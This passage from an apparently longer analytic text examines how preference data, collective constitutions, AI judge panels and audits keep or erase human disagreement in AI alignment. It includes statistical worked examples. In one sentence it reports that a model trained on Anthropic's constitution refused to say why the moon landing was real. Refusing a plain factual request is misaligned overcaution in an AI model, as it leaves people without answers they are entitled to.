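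Some of the extra tags may have been correct. A suggestion can point out a theme that a tired reader missed, and annotators who saw suggestions failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others. But the experiment has no independent answer key, so it can't show whether the suggestions helped annotators notice themes or whether annotators just deferred to them. Annotators who saw suggestions also took longer per excerpt, perhaps because they had to rate the suggestions too.

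People might hold their own views more firmly when choosing a condolence message than when labeling a transcript, but this isn't safe to assume. A developer can prevent the AI's answer from swaying people by collecting each person's answer before showing them the AI's, then keeping both.

Large training sets now mix human and AI judgments in ways that are hard to trace. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and trained reward models on 26 million of them. In the first stage, human annotators verified a small set of pairs. They could consult search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final judgment themselves. Groups of language models then used the human labels as examples to label similar pairs, until the team had about a million.

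Nobody checked labels by hand in the second stage. The system kept a pair and its label if the reward model confidently agreed with the label, and examined the other pairs further. The resulting models outperformed other open reward models on seven benchmarks, so the method works well where one answer is better. It is a poor way to find minority preferences, because a reward model trained on everyone else's labels would disagree with the minority's.

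### Collective Constitutional AI

If the principles have so much influence, the public could write them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt at this by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. The researchers worked with a survey company to select 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match on race because the company's tools didn't track it.

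They also admitted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because unscreened volunteers had submitted a lot of nonsense in pilot runs. The researchers expected this screening to introduce little bias, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But many people who have heard of a product never discuss it, so the screening probably excluded more of the public than that figure suggests.

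Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, including one in favor of free speech even for offensive content and one that put marginalized communities first. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements.

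Polis then sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of each group that agreed:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution that Anthropic was then using for its Claude models. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. A statement that 86 percent of each group supports scores 0.74 and is included. A statement that 95 percent of the larger group and 75 percent of the smaller group support scores 0.71 and is left out, even though 88 percent of all voters agree with it.

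The smaller voting group can block almost any statement, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) understates that group's protection when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Minorities that don't form a voting group of their own have no such power. If 5 percent of each group reject a statement on religious grounds and everybody else accepts it, the statement still scores 0.90. The rule also leaves out statements that divide the two groups, so the final text contains what they share and little about their conflicts.

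Finally, the researchers merged similar statements, so that repetition wouldn't give an idea extra weight, and reworded each one as an instruction to the judge. About half the ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more of its principles described behavior to encourage than behavior to avoid.

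To measure the effect, the team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human feedback about helpfulness:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Stereotyped answers (BBQ) | Less biased in all nine categories | More biased in all nine |
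| Match with Americans' political opinions (OpinionQA) | 2 to 3 points lower for every political group | Higher |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | No significant difference | No significant difference |

People also compared the models for harmlessness, and the ratings differed by 22 Elo points, which means the higher-rated model would be expected to win about 53 percent of comparisons. The paper calls this measure harmlessness in one place and harmfulness in another, so it isn't clear which model did better.

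The lower bias score is the best evidence that public input changed the model. Bias related to disability fell comparatively sharply, as expected from the public's principles. However, with only one model per constitution, some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

Compared with the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, the model trained on a constitution written by Americans stated political opinions that were less like those of Americans, probably because it declined more often to give an opinion. Participants had asked for an impartial model rather than one that answered political questions as they would. The model trained on their constitution was also more willing to state well-supported facts. It explained at length why the moon landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

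The researchers chose the participants and made the final decisions about which statements were relevant, where to set the cutoff and how to word the principles. For example, they removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. They left the model to weigh conflicting principles against each other. They had no direct measure of whether the model obeyed any particular principle, a question that *C3AI* (2025) still described as uninvestigated.

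Huang and colleagues interpret the high level of agreement as a sign of common ground, but it may partly reflect how general the statements were. Nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be respectful, but two people may disagree about whether a particular prayer is respectful. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people can share a principle and disagree about how to apply it, and suggest asking participants to judge particular cases.

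### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI started from cases to compare public opinion with its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a fuller attempt with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English.

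Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four responses to each prompt, three of them written to represent different opinions, and explained their ranking. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec.

Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. There can be deep divisions even when agreement averages 80 percent. For example, the average would be the same if everyone agreed with the model on 60 of 100 comparisons and split evenly on the other 40.

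The figure also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the Model Spec. OpenAI warns that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec.

OpenAI looked for changes to the document that would resolve disagreements between participants and the model. In one approach, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that increased agreement. In another, a researcher read participants' responses and proposed changes, and a model checked the changes against the responses. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated approach missed.

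OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed some and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. Some proposals only clarified wording, while others changed a principle. OpenAI selected the participants and the prompts, and its internal reviewers made the final decisions. They weighed risks that a person who sees one conversation can't easily judge, such as large-scale political manipulation, which is a fair reason not to simply adopt the crowd's rankings. But OpenAI never showed participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognized their own views in them.

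In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence but had no authority. OpenAI looked for preferences that the crowd shared, to update a single set of defaults, and left disagreement for future research, which it suggests could define several defaults for different value systems. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is investing in collective alignment and similar ways of collecting public feedback.

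### Rules that people can read

Written principles are easier to scrutinize than preference labels. People can read a page of principles and object to a specific one, but nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and work out what values they express. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* makes this argument and contrasts principles with the "opaque choices" of crowdworkers. Developers who change their minds can also rewrite a principle and generate new labels instead of hiring people again. Using an AI judge spares annotators from reading abusive text.

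However, the labels also depend on the judge's training, its worked examples and how the system mixes principles, none of which a reader of the constitution can see. Two developers could publish the same sentence about respect and train chatbots that console people quite differently. If developers published the judge's labels for a few hundred disputed examples alongside the principles, critics could see what "respectful" means in practice.

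### A panel of AI judges

Because AI labels are cheap, a developer can run many judges instead of one. For example, a group of Catholics could write one set of principles and a group of humanists another, and a separate judge could apply each set. If the developer doesn't average the verdicts, it can use them to train several reward functions, as in pairwise calibration, or show users more than one answer.

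Such a panel will always produce varied labels because its prompts differ. To test whether this variety reflects how people differ, the developer needs a sample of real Catholics and humanists who did not help write the principles. They should judge comparisons that nobody used to adjust the prompts. The panel's split on each comparison should match theirs more closely than a simple baseline does, such as predicting the average split every time. The panel should also match the spread of judgments within each group. If a quarter of the Catholics prefer the secular condolence but the Catholic judge never picks it, the panel is reproducing a stereotype.

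The developer can also test the panel by paraphrasing the humanists' principles without changing their meaning. Suppose the panel's verdicts then move by 20 points, while real humanists' answers move by only 3 points when they answer the same questions again a week later. Most of the panel's movement would then come from the wording of the prompt. A similar test is to replace the underlying model while keeping the principles. Even if the models agree, their verdicts could still be wrong, since models from different companies can share the same mistakes.

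These checks cost far less than labeling everything by hand. With 20 people judging each of 500 comparisons, the developer would have 10,000 human judgments and could use them to test a panel that then labels millions of pairs. The developer would have to repeat the checks for new subjects and as opinions change.

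## Checking whether a feedback process is pluralistic

People who judge a finished chatbot often see only a summary, such as "1,000 people took part, and 70 percent preferred the new version." To find out whether the process preserved people's disagreements, an auditor has to trace what happened to the participants and their answers at each step, then test the model with people who had no part in training it.

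### The records to ask for

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| How many people the developer invited, tested, hired and later removed, by group | The stage at which a group dropped out |
| Full instructions and worked examples | Whether annotators gave their own views or applied the developer's |
| Gold labels | Whether a test of facts or attention also tested values |
| Rules for pay, bonuses and removal | What annotators stood to lose by disagreeing |
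| The candidate responses and how the developer produced them | Whether a minority's preferred answer was ever available |
| Number of labels per annotator | Whether a few people supplied most of the data |
| Every label before filtering, and the filtering rules | How much disagreement the developer deleted |
| Aggregation rule and strength of training | How a split in the labels became the model's behavior |

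The final panel's demographics can hide whom earlier stages removed, so a check also needs counts of each group at every stage. Suppose a minority makes up 20 percent of the population. A developer tests 1,000 people from the majority and 400 from the minority against its gold labels, and 800 and 200 of them pass. The final panel is 20 percent minority, but only because the developer recruited extra minority participants to make up for a test that removed half of them. Those who remain may agree with the developer more than the minority as a whole does.

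### What developers and researchers disclose

Outsiders rarely get these records. Chalkidis searched the public documents of six model families for answers to ten questions, including how the developer hired annotators and how it filtered their labels. He graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete by the standards of open science). Only the early documents for the GPT, Claude and Llama families gave high-quality information.

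Even the early documents had gaps. Only OpenAI published its full annotator guidelines, and only Anthropic published its preference data. Meta reported that it collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but not how many people made them or who those people were. Chalkidis found nothing about how Google and Alibaba hired annotators for Gemma and Qwen, or how many comparisons they collected.

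Developers disclose less in later documents. OpenAI adds nothing about the annotators in its reports on GPT-4 and later models, and in its reports on Claude 3 and 4, Anthropic says only that it works with several data work platforms. Chalkidis suggests that developers have shifted their attention to reasoning, have little new to report about human feedback, or now rely mostly on AI-generated data, though he doesn't rule out secrecy. The grades are one person's judgments of documents up to August 2025. They measure disclosure, so a low grade doesn't show that a developer treated its annotators or their disagreements badly.

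Academic researchers disclose more, but often leave out what an auditor would most need. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at major language-processing venues between 2018 and 2025:

| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
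| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

These figures may be too favorable because the researchers used keywords to find papers that emphasize annotation. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the details from the papers. On a test set of 72 tasks, it matched the agreed human answers 79.9 percent of the time, about as often as two people matched each other.

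Reporting improved from 2018 to 2021, but improved more slowly after a major conference introduced a checklist in 2022. Researchers who used annotators to evaluate models reported less than those who used them to build datasets. When a paper claims that people prefer a new model, readers are therefore likely to learn less about those people than they would about the annotators of a new dataset. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective tasks also report relevant facts about annotators' backgrounds, such as age, nationality and politics, without collecting sensitive data unnecessarily.

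### Who rates and how the developer uses the ratings

An auditor with limited time needs to know which of these choices affect the model most. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied both the people whose ratings trained a model and the technical methods.

The study used the 27,375 ratings from the United States and Germany mentioned earlier. The 1,095 participants came from Prolific, a platform for online studies. Each rated five AI responses to prompts about gender on five dimensions: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, using a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." The 1,761 responses came from a model without safety filters, and about three people rated each one.

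People rated the same response differently in 85 percent of cases. This figure includes differences between "agree" and "strongly agree," so people didn't necessarily take opposite sides.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, and the differences in people's answers are smaller. If 50 percent of women rated a response above a given level of toxicity, about 45 percent of comparable men would. If 50 percent of White participants rated a response above a given level of emotional awareness, about 59 percent of comparable Black participants would.

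The researchers then trained seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the change in score from the untrained models, so a more negative number means a larger drop in toxicity.

| What varied | Version | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Handling of disagreement | Every rating kept | −0.242 |
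| | Average rating | −0.229 |
| | Majority vote | −0.158 |
| | One person's rating | −0.146 |
| | Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
| | Two points | −0.198 |
| Optimization, for toxicity and emotional awareness together | DPO | −0.159 |
| | GRPO | −0.020 |

The choice of raters made less difference. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, which GPT-4o-mini scored as 0 or 1, models trained on liberals' ratings averaged 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings averaged 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

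How disagreement was handled had the largest effect, with a gap of 0.203 between keeping every rating and keeping only unanimous ones. The choice between DPO and GRPO came next, at 0.139. The gap between the five-point and two-point scales was 0.044, about the same size as the group effects. Ali and colleagues' conclusion that technical choices mattered more than who did the rating therefore doesn't hold for the choice of scale.

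Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did. The researchers take this as evidence that disagreement contains useful information, but the amount of data may explain much of the gap. Keeping every rating gave the models about 5,500 ratings to learn from, while majority voting left one label for each of the 1,761 responses. Unanimous ratings covered only about 15 percent of the responses, or roughly 260.

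Storing every dissent can't explain why averaging did so well, since averaging also leaves one label per response. A dissenter's very low or very high rating shifts the average but doesn't change a majority vote. The average still loses information about disagreement, because three ratings of "neutral" have the same average as one "agree," one "neutral" and one "disagree." The experiment is therefore better evidence against majority votes than for storing every dissent.

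The experiment also didn't measure pluralism. Nobody from the groups whose ratings trained the models judged the results, so it can't show whether women preferred the model trained on women's ratings. Instead, an AI judged the responses using one definition of toxicity for everyone. Two experts checked 50 of the responses and agreed with the AI judge 85 percent of the time on average, but two experts can't represent the groups.

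The group comparisons are also hard to interpret. Conservative and Black participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower. Perhaps people who approve of most responses give a model fewer contrasts to learn from. People within each group also disagreed a lot, with chance-corrected agreement on toxicity of only 0.33 to 0.44. The sample included only 138 Black participants, who supplied about 690 ratings per dimension.

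The study's design has other limits. The researchers varied one factor at a time, so they can't say whether keeping every rating matters more when the raters are more diverse. They made the shorter scales by converting five-point ratings instead of asking people again, and the two-point version dropped every "neutral" rating. Their quality checks removed about 25 percent of the people they recruited, and their demographic table covers only those who remained. DPO's advantage may not generalize, since GRPO did slightly better in some of Zhang and colleagues' tests with negatively correlated responses.

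### Testing the model

Even if records show that a process should have preserved disagreement, the model may not reflect that disagreement. The most direct test is to ask people who took no part in training to compare the new and old models on new prompts, without knowing which is which. The auditor reports the results separately for each group and later asks some people the same questions again to check whether their preferences are stable.

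A second test compares predicted and actual splits. If a reward model predicts that 60 percent of people will prefer the secular condolence to the religious one, about 60 percent of new people should. For each comparison, let q be the predicted share and s the share among the n people asked. The estimated error is the average over all comparisons of

(q − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1)

The second term removes the part of the squared gap that comes from asking only n people. If the prediction is 60 percent and four people out of ten agree, the squared gap is 0.04, but chance accounts for about 0.027 of that. The estimate from a single comparison is too noisy to use and can be negative, but the average over several hundred comparisons is informative.

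A model can pass this test for the whole population even if it fails for every group. Suppose 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of another, equally large group prefer the religious reply. A prediction of 50 percent matches the population exactly but is off by 40 points for each group. If the developer claims that its model adapts to different users, the auditor should calculate the error within each group.

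Auditors also shouldn't compare the raw scores of two reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) explains that each model has its own scale, so a lead of 2 points in one may mean the same as a lead of 10 in another. Shares of people and win rates don't have this problem. A high score from a reward model can't replace new human judgments either. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.330 between reward models' scores and people's average scores, and 0.305 for AI judges.

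A third test measures the range of a model's answers to contested prompts. An auditor can find these prompts with Gini impurity, one of the measures of disagreement used in *Artificial Hivemind*. Gini impurity is the chance that two randomly chosen annotators give different labels. It is 48 percent when opinion splits 60 to 40, and under 10 percent when it splits 95 to 5. The auditor then collects perhaps 100 of the model's answers to each prompt and has people sort them by the view they express. If none of the 100 offers religious support, the model probably offers it less than 3 percent of the time.

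The auditor should judge the results against the kind of pluralism the developer promised. An Overton-pluralistic model should show the range of views within each answer, a steerable model between users, and a distributional model across repeated answers. A model that answers at random would also show a wide range, so the auditor should include factual questions whose answers should stay the same.

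The last test is whether the result would hold with a different sample of annotators or responses. To resample annotators, the auditor draws a new panel of the same size from the original one, allowing repeats, and reruns the aggregation. The auditor does this several hundred times. In the earlier example of the three condolences, where a single score favors the general reply, resampling the 100 annotators changes the winner only about 1 percent of the time, but removing the religious reply makes the secular one win. Resampling only the annotators would miss this sensitivity, so an auditor has to resample the responses too.

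The auditor should resample whole people instead of individual labels, because one person's labels tend to be alike. If N labels come from people who each gave m of them, they contain about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent labels, where ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same person. With 50 people, 20 labels each and a correlation of 0.2, 1,000 labels are worth about 208. The margin of error on an even split is then about 7 points instead of 3.

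### Why simulated people are weak evidence

Finding new people for every version of a model is slow and expensive. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) provides a set of simulated people whom developers can question as often as they like. It starts with demographic profiles from US census survey records and adds personality traits, values and habits. GPT-4 filled in further details and rejected inconsistent profiles, leaving 1,586 personas.

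The dataset uses 3,868 questions from PRISM that were likely to divide people. GPT-4 wrote an ordinary answer to a question, then rewrote it to suit a persona. The rewritten answer is assumed to be the one the persona prefers. The dataset contains 317,200 such pairs, 200 for each persona. When GPT-4 played the persona and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96 percent of the time. This checks GPT-4 against itself, since it also wrote both answers.

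The check with humans has a similar weakness. Eighty people each imitated one of 20 personas, and GPT-4 imitated the same ones. Agreement between them, corrected for chance, was mostly 0.6 to 0.8. This shows that people and GPT-4 act out a written description in similar ways, but not that either chooses as a person who fits the description would. If an atheist participant and GPT-4 share a mistaken stereotype of an elderly Catholic, they will agree with each other and both misjudge what she would choose.

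Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated feedback may not match real preferences and that the personas represent only the United States. A newer model might play the personas more convincingly, but the developer would still have to compare its choices with those of real people who fit the personas, as with simulated annotators in training.

The testbed is more useful for finding failures than for proving success. A personalization method that can't learn the preferences of a simulated person with a detailed profile and consistent tastes will probably struggle with real people. But a method that succeeds may only have learned to match GPT-4's predictions of what a certain kind of person would like.

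### An audit of a 70 percent preference

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people for one overall verdict each and announces that 70 percent prefer its new model to the old one. An auditor asks for the results by group and learns that 800 people belong to group A and 200 to group B. In group A, 640 people (80 percent) prefer the new model, but in group B only 60 (30 percent) do. The total is 700, so the announcement is accurate, even though 70 percent of group B prefer the old model.

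The auditor then works out how certain the figure for group B is. The table shows the 95 percent range for that figure and for smaller samples in which 30 percent also prefer the new model.

| People asked | Share who prefer the new model | Likely range in the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 800 from group A | 80% | 77–83% |
| 200 from group B | 30% | 24–37% |
| 50 from group B | 30% | 19–44% |
| 20 from group B | 30% | 15–52% |
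| 10 from group B | 30% | 11–60% |

With 200 people from group B, the auditor can be confident that most of the group prefer the old model, but with only 20, as in a total sample of 100, the group might be evenly divided. The same problem arises if the auditor divides group B further. If it includes only ten people over 65 and three of them prefer the new model, the true share for older members could be anywhere from 11 to 60 percent, which is too wide a range to tell whether the new model fails them. To estimate a share near 30 percent to within 5 points, the auditor would need about 320 people from the subgroup.

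Checking many subgroups creates false alarms. If the new model were equally popular in 20 separate subgroups and the auditor tested each one at the usual 5 percent level, at least one would appear to differ about 64 percent of the time. The auditor should therefore choose the important subgroups before seeing the results, and test any surprising finding again on new people.

The overall figure also depends on whom the sample represents. If preferences within each group stay the same but group B makes up half of the model's users instead of a fifth, 55 percent of users prefer the new model. If group B makes up more than 60 percent, most users prefer the old one.

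The recruitment records are the next thing to check. Suppose the developer screened these 1,000 people with the gold-label test described earlier, and 200 of the 400 applicants from group B failed. If only 10 percent of those 200 would have preferred the new model, the share of all 400 who prefer it would be 20 percent instead of 30. If the developer never asked them, the share could be anywhere from 15 to 65 percent. This range is much wider than the margin of error in the table, which doesn't account for people the developer removed.

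Finally, the auditor has to find out why group B prefers the old model. If its members mostly dislike longer answers, a length setting may be enough. If the new model has stopped mentioning religious support to grieving people, the developer should check whether the annotators ever saw a reply that mentioned it, and whether those who preferred that reply failed the screening test.
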